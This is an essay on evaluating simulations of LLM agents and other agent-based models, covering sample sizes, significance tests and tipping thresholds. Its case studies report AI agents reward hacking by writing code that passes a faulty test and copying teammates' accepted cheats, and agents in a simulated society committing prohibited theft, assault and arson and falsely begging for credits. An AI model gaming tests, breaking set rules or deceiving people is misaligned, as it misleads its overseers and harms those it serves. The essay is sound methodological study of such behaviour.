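4. *Does the program get a known answer right?* Two tit-for-tat players should earn 600 points each over 200 rounds, and a population with no mutation and only one strategy should never change. More elaborate mathematics can find subtler problems. Norman Ehrentreich analyzed a well-known artificial stock market this way and showed that its mutation rule, which was supposed to be neutral, pushed results in one direction. The finding did not refute some of the model's most important conclusions.

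5. *Does the result survive a different update order?* The reviewer should try simultaneous updates, a fixed sequence and a new random sequence each round. In the spatial game, having only about 15% of players update out of step was enough to end cooperation at high temptation. If the order matters, the authors need to explain why theirs resembles the target.

6. *Does the result survive longer runs?* Ten times the original length is a reasonable start, but it would not necessarily reveal a slow collapse like the one in the norms model. A plot of the outcome over time helps, because a trend that is still moving at the end of the run means that the authors stopped too early.

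LLM agents need some further checks, because much of their behavior comes from outside the simulation's code:

- The exact model version and the dates of the runs. A company can change or withdraw the model behind a familiar name, so the authors should also save every prompt and reply.
- The full prompt, including standing instructions and the way the harness presents earlier moves. The authors should also report how the harness treats an unclear reply. If it records every unclear reply as "cooperate", it can create cooperation that no agent chose.
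- The sampling temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words. Results at one temperature may not hold at another, and setting it to zero does not guarantee identical replies.
- Reworded and reordered options. Researchers can replace "cooperate" and "defect" with neutral labels, describe the same payoffs in a different story, and reverse the order of the choices.

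Suppose an agent picks the first of two listed options 70% of the time, regardless of the payoffs. If "cooperate" is always listed first, the simulation will show 70% cooperation. Reversing the order will lower this to 30%, which shows that the original figure came from the order of the options.

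## How much a large number of runs is worth

A correct program can still produce a misleading figure if researchers run it too few times. More runs fix that problem and usually take little computing time when the agents follow hand-written rules, so published totals can reach the thousands or millions.

Suppose a simulation would end in cooperation in half of all runs. The share observed in a finite number of runs will differ from 50% by chance, and the standard error measures the typical size of that difference. For a long-run share *p* and *n* independent runs, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Suppose also that the real AI systems of interest would cooperate 30% of the time, so the model error is 20 percentage points.

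| Runs | Standard error | Range within two standard errors of 50% | Model error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 points | 40% to 60% | 20 points | 20.6 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 49% to 51% | 20 points | 20.0 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 points | 49.9% to 50.1% | 20 points | 20.0 points |

Going from 100 runs to a million makes the estimate of the model's result 100 times more precise, but brings it only 0.6 percentage points closer to the true figure of 30%. Even the widest range in the table excludes that figure.

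In practice nobody knows the model error, so authors report only the standard error. A reviewer can still ask how large the model error might be. About 600 runs reduce the standard error to 2 points, but few people would claim to know to within 2 points how much the results of a simplified game differ from those of advanced AI.

### Significance tests that cannot fail

Many papers compare two settings of a simulation and report a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the settings had the same long-run result. By convention, researchers call a difference "statistically significant" if the p-value is below 0.05.

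Field experiments are expensive, so a small p-value there often means that the effect is fairly large. In a simulation, authors can shrink the p-value by leaving the program running. Suppose that changing a parameter raises cooperation from 50% to 51%. If the observed difference is also one point, the p-values are:

| Runs at each setting | p-value |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.65 |
| 20,000 | 0.046 |
| 100,000 | 0.000008 |
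| 1,000,000 | Less than 10⁻⁴⁴ |

White, Rassweiler and colleagues (2014) argue in *Ecologists should not use statistical significance tests to interpret simulation model results* that modelers should give up these tests. Their reasons are that the number of runs determines the p-value and that the programmer already knows the settings differ, having written the difference into the code.

Their main example is a model of a rocky reef with lobsters, sea urchins and seaweeds. Its developers used about 24,000 runs to compare three formulas for how lobsters hunt, and got a p-value below 10⁻¹⁵. But after comparing the results by eye, they concluded that the choice of formula had little effect. If their test was an ordinary analysis of variance, the test statistic implies that the formula explained only about 0.6% of the variation in outcomes.

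The claim that a difference always exists is a little too strong. For example, Galán and Izquierdo proved that starting conditions don't affect the long-run results of Axelrod's norms model. Statistical tests are also more useful with LLM agents. Researchers don't write the effect of a reworded prompt into the code, and each run costs money, so they may need to know whether a difference between two small groups of agents is due to chance.

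In both cases, the size of the difference matters more than the p-value. White and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how large a difference would be important and then reporting the observed difference.

### Why more runs cannot make the evidence arbitrarily strong

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result supports a claim. It is the probability of the result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way.

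The following example is illustrative, and its numbers are assumptions. Let *r* be the chance that a simulation shares the target's mechanism. If it does, assume generously that it produces the result exactly when the claim about AI is true. If it doesn't, assume that it produces the same result half the time, whether or not the claim is true. The probability of the result is then:

- *r* + (1 − *r*)/2 if the claim is true
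- (1 − *r*)/2 if the claim is false

Dividing one by the other gives a likelihood ratio of (1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*). The last column shows how far the result should move someone who initially gave the claim a 20% chance.

| Chance that the model shares the mechanism | Likelihood ratio | New probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 19 | 83% |

The formula does not include the number of runs because the example assumes the authors know the model's long-run result exactly. With too few runs, the ratio is lower because luck can reverse the observed result. If *r* is 0.5 and the chance of a reversal is 10%, the ratio is 2.3. Adding enough runs to cut that chance to 1% raises the ratio to 2.9, but no number of runs can raise it above 3.

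The ratio also depends on how likely an irrelevant model is to produce the result. Suppose *r* is 0.5. If irrelevant models would produce the result 90% of the time, perhaps because authors tend to adjust their settings until something dramatic happens, the ratio is only 2.1. If irrelevant models would produce it only 10% of the time, the ratio is 11.

This limit exists because an irrelevant simulation is wrong in the same way every time. In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann analyzed repeated measurements from an instrument that might be unreliable, and treated unreliable instruments as giving random answers. If an irrelevant simulation gave a new random answer in each run, ten identical results would be good evidence that the simulation was relevant, with a likelihood ratio above 1,000 when *r* is 0.5.

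*The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau 2013) instead treats unreliable sources as systematically biased. This describes most simulations better, because a program with the wrong mechanism still has a stable long-run result, and more runs only estimate that result more precisely.

A second model with different assumptions can add more evidence than further runs of the first. If two models each have an independent 50% chance of sharing the target's mechanism, and both produce the result, their combined ratio is 3 × 3 = 9. But if both models use the same unrealistic payoffs, they can both be wrong for the same reason. Philosophers disagree about when varied evidence is better than repeated evidence. Claveau argues that it is better when the sources are biased but fully independent, while *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* describes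 a model in which it sometimes isn't.

### When agents influence one another

The standard error formula assumes independent observations. Agents that share a world, read each other's messages, or run on the same language model may not be independent. Anthropic has published evidence that copies of one model act alike.

Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between the behavior of two agents in the same group. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if all agents in a group always do the same thing. In a group of *m* agents, each agent is correlated with *m* − 1 others, which multiplies the variance of the group's average by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ compared with independent agents. Statisticians call this factor the design effect. Dividing the number of agents by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would provide as much information.

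Suppose a study has 20 groups of 1,000 agents and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.1 = 100.9, so the 20,000 agents are worth about 198 independent observations. For an outcome near 50%, the standard error is 3.6 percentage points, about ten times the 0.35 points that 20,000 independent agents would give.

Making the groups larger barely increases the effective sample size. With a million agents in each of the 20 groups, it would still be just under 200. Dividing the original 20,000 agents into 1,000 groups of 20 would raise it to about 6,900.

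This form of the design effect applies to an average across all the groups. If researchers instead compare two conditions within each group, whatever the group's members share largely cancels out, so the comparison can be much more precise.

### What the authors counted

A study can have several sample sizes, and which one matters depends on the question. *Commons*, a page of open research data, lists a survival-game study called Agora-12 with 60 experiments, 720 agents, 24,923 decisions and four models.

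| Question | Relevant count |
|---|---|
| How often do these agents make a particular choice in this game? | 24,923 decisions, reduced for correlation within agents and experiments |
| How do groups of these agents usually end up? | 60 experiments |
| Do language models in general behave this way? | Four models |

Authors can also count the same agent again in every round, which multiplies the total without adding agents. A reviewer should therefore identify the unit the conclusion is about and check how many of those the authors observed.

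### Twenty thousand agents from six models

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking here means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected the wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Agents were told not to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to write "ABORT" and explain why if they could not finish the task as specified.

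In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In later experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, with each submission labeled accepted or rejected. Among those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheat only partly protected against further cheating. An AI reviewer approved one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Warnings could work better. When the record had no labels, an honest agent's warning in the team chat reduced cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18 of 84.

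Sampling error is not a serious problem for differences this large. Most conditions had 84 agents, with six attempts at each of 14 problems. Even if all six attempts at a problem always came out the same way, leaving only 14 independent observations per condition, a split of 13 out of 14 against 1 out of 14 would happen by luck only about once in 100,000 times. Vaid also compared conditions problem by problem, so differences in difficulty could not easily distort the results.

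The total of 20,111 is less informative, because almost half of it comes from one experiment with 2,292 agents, each counted once in each of four rounds. They worked in 12 networks of 256 positions. Each network contained 191 of these agents, one planted agent that always cheated and 64 planted agents that were always honest. Every agent could see the code of six neighbors.

On one programming problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% when the planted honest agents gave no warnings. On the other problem, nobody copied the planted cheater in 3,055 submissions. This experiment provides two conflicting observations for a claim about how cheating spreads on programming problems in general.

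Correlation also matters when agents share a network. Cheating reached 34% of agents in networks with random links and 26% in networks where an agent's neighbors were also each other's neighbors. The published counts imply two networks of each kind, so each percentage describes 382 agents. If those agents were independent, the gap would be 2.4 standard errors, which is statistically significant. A correlation of only 0.01 within networks would reduce it to 1.4, which is not. Vaid rightly notes that the design had little power to detect such a difference.

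For a claim about AI agents in general, the relevant count is six models. Five came from OpenAI, and one of those, gpt-5.6-luna, supplied at least four-fifths of the agents. The sixth, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

In one of Vaid's pooled estimates, seeing an accepted cheat multiplied the odds of cheating by about 63. As planned in advance, this estimate left out any set of results with no cheating under either condition. That is reasonable, because an odds ratio can't be calculated from such results. But the estimate therefore describes only models that sometimes cheat, and a reader could mistake it for an average over all six models.

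Details of the setup can matter more than sample size. In one comparison, 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, although they had seen no one else cheat. Only 4 of 68 agents cheated without that sentence, but they worked in teams, while the agents who read it worked alone.

In a different setup, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found the opposite ordering of companies, which they reported in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 copied one kind of cheat up to 84.9% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 copied cheats less than 1% of the time. The two studies used different model versions, which may explain part of the reversal. But Claude Opus 4.7 copied a second kind of cheat at most 18.6% of the time, so the kind of cheat mattered a great deal even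 for one model. Running thousands more agents in either setup would not show which result applies to a company's deployed coding agents.

### Five societies with one reported run each

The company Emergence AI built Emergence World, a simulated society of LLM agents that runs for weeks. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) put ten agents in each of five worlds for 15 days. Agents could vote on laws, trade and publish essays, and they died if they ran out of energy. They also had tools for theft, assault and arson, though the rules prohibited these acts. Four worlds each used a different language model, and the fifth mixed all four.

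| World | Survivors out of 10 | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, after about four days | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within seven days | 2 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 |

The crime totals come from *EMERGENCE WORLD*, Emergence AI's own announcement. For the mixed world, the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237 crimes instead of 352, which suggests that the two counts differ in definition, period or run.

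Each row describes one run. Akkil and colleagues write that they ran each configuration "several times" and got a consistent overall outcome, although specific numbers varied. They don't give the number of runs in the main text, and they released logs only for the representative runs.

One run gives little evidence about how likely an outcome is. If a society has probability *q* of collapsing in each run, the chance that it survives *n* independent runs is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. A common upper limit for *q* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. After one run without a collapse, the limit is 95%. After three runs it is 63%, and after ten it is 26%. If "several" means three, survival in every run would still be compatible with a model whose societies collapse more than half the time.

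But the differences between the worlds are also very large. If repeated runs of each configuration gave nearly the same result, a few runs would be enough to show that the differences were not luck. Readers would need the outcome of every run to judge whether the results were that consistent.

The thousands of actions within a world can't replace additional runs, because the agents influence each other. Deepak Akkil, the paper's first author, says in the Indian science magazine Shaastra that "if I hug an agent, that agent tends to hug other agents", and that crimes cascade in the same way. Ten agents interacting for 15 days are therefore one observation for a question about how societies develop.

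Emergence AI concludes from the mixed world that safety is a property of the ecosystem and not of the model alone. It reports that Claude agents, which were peaceful by themselves, adopted intimidation and theft when they lived with other models. The paper counts three prohibited acts by Claude agents in that world, out of 8,168 actions, and all three were by the same agent. This shows that a Claude agent can break the rules in such a world, but it is very weak evidence that the other agents taught it to, since nobody knows how often a Claude agent would do the same in repeated all-Claude worlds.

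The ranking of the models also depends on what one counts. *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, a Fortune article (Angelo, 2026), calls Claude "the safest" in its headline. The Claude world had no crimes but the most confirmed deception. In 18 cases, one of its agents begged for credits by falsely claiming to have none, compared with four cases in the Grok world.

But the Claude agents lived much longer. The Claude world had 150 agent-days (ten agents for 15 days), while the Grok world had at most about 40. The Claude world had about 0.12 confirmed deceptions per agent-day, and the Grok world had at least 0.10. The same adjustment removes most of the apparent gap in crime between Gemini and Grok, since both worlds had about 4.6 crimes per agent-day.

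Akkil and colleagues make no statistical claims about how the models rank. Satya Nitta, the company's chief executive and one of the paper's authors, made a much stronger claim in remarks reported by the technology news site Verdict, saying that no amount of model-level guardrails could prevent such systems from becoming unpredictable over time. A few runs can show that particular guardrails failed in a particular world, but however many times the company repeats them, they can't show that all possible guardrails would fail.

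### When many runs do help

Rare events are one good reason for a large number of runs. If a failure happens in one run out of 10,000, a study with 100 runs will miss it 99% of the time. Researchers need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

A large number of runs without a failure is also informative. If none of *n* independent runs fails, the formula used for collapsing societies gives an upper limit of roughly 3/*n* on the failure rate when *n* is large. For 1,000 runs, the limit is about 0.3%. This limit applies to the model, and the target's rate could be higher.

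The limit also assumes that the observations are independent. In Vaid's networks, no cheating in 3,055 submissions would imply a rate below 0.1% if the submissions were independent, but they came from about four networks working on the same problem. If cheating spread through none of four networks, the upper limit on how often it spreads through a network would be 53%, and only for that problem.

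Many runs can also determine the winner when programs' scores are close, as the 25,000 repetitions of Axelrod's second tournament did. The question there was about the programs themselves, so the answer didn't depend on how accurately the model represented anything else.

White and colleagues describe other good uses of statistics on simulated data. Researchers can measure how much of the variation in outcomes comes from each factor, which may not take many runs. The paper's example, a simulation of drifting marine larvae in the Baltic Sea, used only three runs for each of 216 combinations of factors. Researchers can also simulate a planned experiment to find out how many observations it needs. Vaid chose the sample sizes for the cheating experiments this way.

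Parameter sweeps often need the most runs. Ten parameters with three values each make 3¹⁰ = 59,049 settings, so a million runs spread evenly across them would give only about 17 runs per setting. For an outcome that occurs in about half of runs, the standard error at each setting would be about 12 percentage points, which is too large for close comparisons between individual settings.

If the authors want to know only how much of this range produces the result, they can draw 1,000 settings at random and run each one once. The standard error of the estimated share would then be at most 1.6 percentage points. That share depends on the range the authors chose, so it isn't the probability that the result holds for real AI systems.

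A sweep can reduce uncertainty about the target in a way that repeating one setting cannot. If nobody knows a parameter's real value but the result appears at every plausible value, the uncertainty no longer matters much. But a sweep doesn't test anything the program keeps fixed. Nowak and May could have run their spatial game at a million settings, and every player would still have updated at the same time.

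## How much a sharp threshold is worth

A parameter sweep sometimes turns up a value at which the result flips. These thresholds attract attention because they look like laws and seem to mark a safe limit. Some are mathematical facts about a game, while others come from how someone wrote the agents or measured the outcome.

### A threshold that can be derived

Axelrod's proof that an established population of tit-for-tat players resists newcomers of a single kind holds only if future rounds matter enough, and how much they must matter can be calculated. After every round, there is a chance *w* of another one. The four payoffs are T for defecting alone (5 points in Axelrod's tournaments), R for mutual cooperation (3), P for mutual defection (1) and S for cooperating alone (0).

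Tit for tat looks only at the last move, so a newcomer playing against it is always in one of two situations: tit for tat is about to cooperate, or it is about to defect. The chance of another round never changes, so the newcomer's best plan needs only one move for each situation. A newcomer that cooperates whenever tit for tat is about to cooperate earns exactly what tit for tat earns. Only two other plans remain, and both begin with a defection:

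- *Always defect.* The newcomer gets T once and P in every later round.
- *Alternate.* The newcomer defects when tit for tat is about to cooperate and cooperates when it is about to defect. It gets T, S, T, S and so on.

Two tit-for-tat players expect R + *w*R + *w*²R + …, which adds up to R/(1 − *w*). A newcomer that always defects expects T + *w*P/(1 − *w*). Tit for tat does at least as well if

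R/(1 − *w*) ≥ T + *w*P/(1 − *w*).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *w* and rearranging gives *w* ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

A newcomer that alternates expects (T + *w*S)/(1 − *w*²). Multiplying by 1 − *w*² turns the comparison into R(1 + *w*) ≥ T + *w*S, which gives *w* ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

Tit for tat has to resist both plans, so the threshold is the larger of these two fractions. With Axelrod's payoffs, the fractions are 1/2 and 2/3, so the threshold is 2/3 and matches need to last three rounds on average. If T is 4 instead of 5, both fractions are 1/3 and matches need to last only one and a half rounds on average.

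Every repeated prisoner's dilemma has a threshold of this kind between 0 and 1. This follows from the definition, which requires that T > R > P > S and that two players earn more by cooperating than by taking turns to exploit each other. But the threshold can be almost anywhere in that range. With the other payoffs unchanged, it is about 0.05 if T is 3.1 and about 0.97 if T is 5.9. If two AI systems face a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a reviewer can conclude that tit for tat would have some threshold there, but someone would have to measure the payoffs to show that it is 2/3.

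Even an exact threshold can look gradual in a short simulation. If *w* is 0.65, just below 2/3, an alternating newcomer averages 8.66 points per match and tit for tat averages 8.57. If strategies spread in proportion to their scores, a few newcomers would take about 70 generations to double their share.

### One person in a hundred

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, by the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), gives the best-known example of an outcome that depends on a tiny detail. In the example, 100 people stand in a square, and each will join a riot once a certain number of others have joined. Granovetter calls this number the person's threshold. "Personal threshold" is a clearer name because the number describes one person, not the whole system.

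Suppose the personal thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, until all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody follows. Granovetter imagines newspapers reporting a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among "solid citizens" in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

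The example doesn't depend on such a neat list of thresholds. Granovetter also tried a bell-shaped distribution of thresholds with an average of 25. As he increased the standard deviation, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 when the standard deviation reached about 12.2. He also imagined a city in which each threshold from 0% to 99% is equally common and crowds of 100 gather at random. More than half of these crowds would produce no rioters or only one, because they would contain nobody with a threshold of 0%, or nobody with a threshold of 1% to follow the first rioter.

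These results depend on a strict rule that someone with a threshold of 2 never joins a single rioter, however long the riot lasts. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) replaced this rule with a probability of joining that rises smoothly as the riot approaches the person's threshold. When the riot was 10 percentage points short of someone's threshold, that person had a 12% chance of joining at each step. At 20 points short, the chance was 2%. People could also leave the riot.

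Macy and Evtushenko drew 100 random crowds at Granovetter's critical point, with an average threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2. Under the strict rule, about a quarter of the riots spread to nearly everyone and the rest fizzled out. With the smoother rule, nearly all of them spread to everyone within 25 steps. The crowds were as varied as before, but a gap in the thresholds no longer stopped the riot, because someone eventually joined before their threshold was reached.

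This change made the rule both smoother and more random, so Macy and Evtushenko tested randomness alone. They restored the strict cut-off but had people make the wrong choice 3% of the time. These errors alone were enough to get the riots past the gaps.

Randomness made some crowds less predictable. Under the strict rule, some crowds with too few instigators had always stayed calm. With randomness they sometimes rioted, because one person joined by mistake and others followed. Small differences still decided the outcome, but now in crowds less prone to riot.

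### What can make a change look too sharp

Once a reviewer has ruled out a coding artifact, six other features of a study can still exaggerate a threshold's sharpness.

| Feature | Test |
|---|---|
| Agents follow a step rule | Use a probability that rises gradually |
| Agents are identical | Vary their settings, or mix different language models |
| Agents make no mistakes | Add a small error rate |
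| The sweep has wide gaps | Run more values on both sides of the jump |
| The outcome is pass or fail | Plot the quantity behind it |
| The population is very small, or infinite | Repeat the study at several sizes |

Identical agents produce sharp changes because they all respond at the same point. Suppose every agent in a large population starts cheating once 30% of the population cheats. Planting 30% permanent cheaters then converts everybody else, while planting 29% converts nobody. Variety among the agents can move this jump or remove it. If their personal thresholds are spread evenly from 10% to 50%, the population still tips abruptly, but at 10%. If they are spread evenly from 10% to 110%, where a threshold above 100% means that the agent never cheats, the jump disappears. Total cheating is then 43% with 15% planted, 60% with 20% planted, and 77% with 30% planted.

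This concern applies especially to LLM agents. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models tend to behave like an "average persona". In a number-guessing game, GPT-4 picked the numbers most popular with people, such as 33 and 50, but picked less popular numbers much less often than people did. Wu and colleagues also reviewed 21 simulation studies. Fewer than half explicitly assessed how much the agents' behavior varied, and most of those that did found less variation than among people. They recommend that researchers whose agents vary too little claim only qualitative patterns in group behavior, which would rule out claims about the exact value of a threshold.

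Wu and colleagues discuss simulations of people. A company's AI agents may be copies of one model, so making the simulated agents more varied could make a simulation of them less realistic. The reviewer then has to ask how much the deployed agents differ in their instructions, tools and past experience.

A sweep with wide gaps cannot show what happens between the tested values. If nobody cheats at 20% and everybody does at 30%, the change may be a jump or a steady climb across those ten points. Authors often summarize a finer sweep by fitting an S-shaped curve to the results and reporting only the point where it crosses one half. Every curve that climbs from near zero to near one has such a point, however gradual the climb. Two curves can both cross one half at 25% even if one rises from 10% to 90% over four percentage points and the other over forty. Authors should therefore report the width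 of the change as well as its midpoint.

Pass-or-fail measures can make steady improvement look sudden. If an AI agent must get all ten steps of a task right, raising its reliability on each step from 80% to 90% to 99% raises its success rate on the task from 11% to 35% to 90%. The same improvement would look gradual on a plot of per-step reliability.

A jump can also come from something that changed along with the plotted parameter. Researchers have often reported "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly as language models grow. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) point out in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that developers increasingly use knowledge of the test tasks when they train a model. When every model received the same extra training on task data before testing, the sudden jumps largely vanished, including some that a pass-or-fail measure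 could not explain.

### Does the change sharpen in larger populations?

If agents influence one another enough to cause a real transition, the transition should usually get sharper as the population grows, because chance matters less. Suppose a group tips whenever more than 25% of its members are instigators, and its members are drawn at random from a wider population. In a small group, the share of instigators can easily be far above or below the share in the wider population.

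| Members in the group | Increase in the wider population's share of instigators that raises the chance of tipping from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|
| 25 | About 22 percentage points |
| 100 | About 11 points |
| 10,000 | About 1 point |

Here the change becomes ten times sharper when the group becomes a hundred times larger. Other models can sharpen at different rates. If the members don't influence one another and each becomes a little more likely to cheat as conditions change, the average share of cheaters follows the same gradual curve in groups of every size.

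For this test, a reviewer should plot the average behavior rather than a pass-or-fail score such as "more than half the group cheated." A pass-or-fail score gets sharper in larger groups even if no agent influences another, because a large group's share of cheaters stays closer to its expected value. The reviewer should also check whether the threshold stays in the same place as the population grows. If it keeps drifting toward zero, its value in a group of 50 is a poor guide to its value in a group of a million.

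Equations for an infinite population leave out luck, so they can give a sharp threshold that no small group would show. The one-seventh threshold for tit for tat in five-round matches came from such equations. In a population of 20, two tit-for-tat players are below the threshold and three are above it, but luck in who reproduces could decide the outcome in either case.

Small groups can also mislead in the other direction. With random errors, Macy and Evtushenko found that the outcome in groups of 10 was still very hard to predict after 100 steps, while in groups of 1,000 everyone was rioting within 10 steps. A small group has fewer people who might join by mistake and bigger gaps between one personal threshold and the next.

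### A threshold can depend on when the run stops

*Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) examines how a committed minority can overturn a convention, a shared habit such as which word to use. Ordinary agents sit on a grid or network and adopt whichever of two behaviors they have seen more often among their neighbors. Committed agents always use the new behavior. Shymanski and colleagues tested 432 combinations of settings, each with 50 sizes of committed minority, and estimated how large the minority must be for half the population to adopt the new behavior.

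The committed agents needed to make up roughly 25% of the population to win if they stayed where they were, but only about a tenth as many were needed if they occasionally swapped places with a neighbor. Increasing the population from 100 agents to 1,600 made almost no difference to this threshold, but lengthening the run from 200 steps to 1,000 or 5,000 lowered it substantially. In many settings, the minority always won if it had enough time.

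If a threshold keeps falling as the run gets longer, its value depends partly on when the run was stopped. Shymanski and colleagues recognized this and went on to measure how long the takeover lasts, which is more useful. An operator of a group of AI agents would want to know how many compromised agents could convert the rest before anyone intervened.

Their ordinary agents also follow a step rule, since each one always adopts the behavior it has seen more often. Shymanski and colleagues expect a more random rule to change the numbers but not the general pattern. They may well be right about the direction of the effects, but Macy and Evtushenko's results are a reason to test that expectation.

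### Smoothing the threshold

Suppose a simulation of AI agents flips from mostly honest to mostly dishonest behavior when 25% of the agents are compromised. The simulation passes all six tests in the table, so the jump is a real property of the model. The reviewer then builds other plausible versions, with different payoffs, networks and memory lengths. They all have a sharp threshold, but the thresholds are spread evenly from 10% to 60%.

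If the reviewer has no reason to prefer any version, the chance that a real system has crossed its threshold equals the share of versions with thresholds below the system's value. For a system at 0.3, this is (0.3 − 0.1)/(0.6 − 0.1) = 40%.

| Share of agents compromised | Chance of having crossed, using only the original model | Chance using all plausible versions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0% | 20% |
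| 0.24 | 0% | 28% |
| 0.26 | 100% | 32% |
| 0.30 | 100% | 40% |
| 0.50 | 100% | 80% |

An operator who trusted the original model would work hard to reduce the share from 26% to 24% and then stop. With all the versions included, that reduction lowers the chance of having crossed the threshold by only four points, and stopping at 24% leaves a 28% chance. Each further reduction of the same size helps about as much, until the share falls to 10%.

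The smooth column describes the reviewer's uncertainty. The real system may still change all at once, so a 40% chance of having crossed the threshold doesn't mean that 40% of the agents will be dishonest or that there will be gradual warning of the change.

Evidence about the real system could narrow the 0.1-to-0.6 range of possible thresholds, but more runs of the original model wouldn't. Suppose the real system has operated at 0.3 without tipping, for long enough that it would have tipped if its threshold were lower. The reviewer can then discard every version with a threshold below 0.3, which reduces the chance that the system would tip at 0.35 from 50% to 17%.

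The even spread is also an assumption. If measurements of the real system made values near 0.25 more plausible than the others, the chance would climb faster there. A reviewer can try several reasonable spreads and see whether the practical advice changes.

### Do real groups tip?

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea with 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members met in random pairs and each proposed a name for a pictured face, earning money if the names matched and losing money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added people who always used a different name, making up between 15% and 35% of the group.

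This minority failed in all five groups where it was below 25%, with an average of only 6% of the other members using the new name at the end. In the five groups where it was at least 25%, most of the others adopted the new name. The largest minority that failed was 21%, and the smallest that succeeded was 25%. In one pair of groups, one more person made the difference between failure and success.

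This is good evidence that the size of the minority matters. If it didn't, the five successes would fall on exactly the five largest minorities only once in 252 times. It is weaker evidence that the chance of success jumps suddenly at a threshold. If each smaller minority had a 10% chance of success and each larger one a 90% chance, ten groups would still show this perfect split about a third of the time. Each person made up 3 to 5% of a group, so the experiment couldn't have located the threshold much more precisely than it did.

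Centola and colleagues also simulated the process, using a memory length estimated from the participants' choices. In populations of more than 1,000, the simulated threshold is sharp and barely changes with size. With fewer than 100 interactions, the critical minority can be anywhere from 20% to 30%. Longer memories raise the threshold. They write that 25% is "not expected to be a universal value", and note that people outside the laboratory may be emotionally attached to what they already do.

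*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) reports a similar experiment with LLM agents in populations of 24 or 48. The experiment used three Llama models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2023 or 2024. Randomly paired agents each chose one of two letters, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last few interactions. The researchers started every population in full agreement on one letter, then introduced agents that always chose the other.

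These populations tipped too, but at very different points. The committed group needed to tip them ranged from 2% of the population, a single agent out of 48, to 67%. The threshold depended on the language model and on which letter the population had started with. Some populations came to favor one letter even though individual agents with no history chose the two about equally often. Overturning a favored letter took more committed agents. Populations of one Llama model abandoned the less favored letter without any committed agents.

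The two experiments support the claim that committed minorities can tip groups that are trying to coordinate, whether the members are people or language models. They also show that the threshold can differ widely between settings. The 25% figure would have been far too high in some cases with these LLM agents and far too low in others, and a threshold measured for one letter would not have held for the other.

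The LLM experiment has several features from the table of tests. All the agents in a population ran on the same model, the populations were small, and the outcome was pass or fail. For most of the models, a population counted as flipped only if, within 30 rounds, 95% of its recent interactions were matches, so a slower takeover would have counted as a failure. The agents also behaved almost as if they were following a written step rule. In tests of one Llama model's early moves, agents kept their letter after a match 99.4% of the time and switched after a mismatch 97.3% of the time.

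### Had the models read about the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may have learned about such games during training and reproduced the known result. They described the game to 14 language models and asked each one ten times what it was, what to do after a match and how it would end. Most of the models recognized a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a successful choice. Many also predicted that everyone would end up with the same choice, but less reliably. Barrie and Törnberg also object that the simulation's code has agents keep only the last word that matched, which makes agreement more likely whatever the language model does.

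In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues answer that this rule helps a pair agree but doesn't explain how a whole population does, since pairs that settled on different letters and stuck to them would prevent general agreement. They also asked the models whether they were playing one opponent or a population, and every answer was one opponent. Finally, agents that simply repeated a successful choice would never give up an established convention, yet committed minorities overturned such conventions.

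This last point is the strongest for a reviewer who cares about thresholds. We might expect a model that had memorized the human experiment to tip near 25%, but these populations tipped anywhere from 0% to 67%. Barrie and Törnberg's objection is more convincing against the claim that agreement arose spontaneously than against the tipping results. It still has some force, though, because training could have taught the models to switch after a mismatch. Flint Ashery and colleagues agree that contamination is a real problem for this kind of research.

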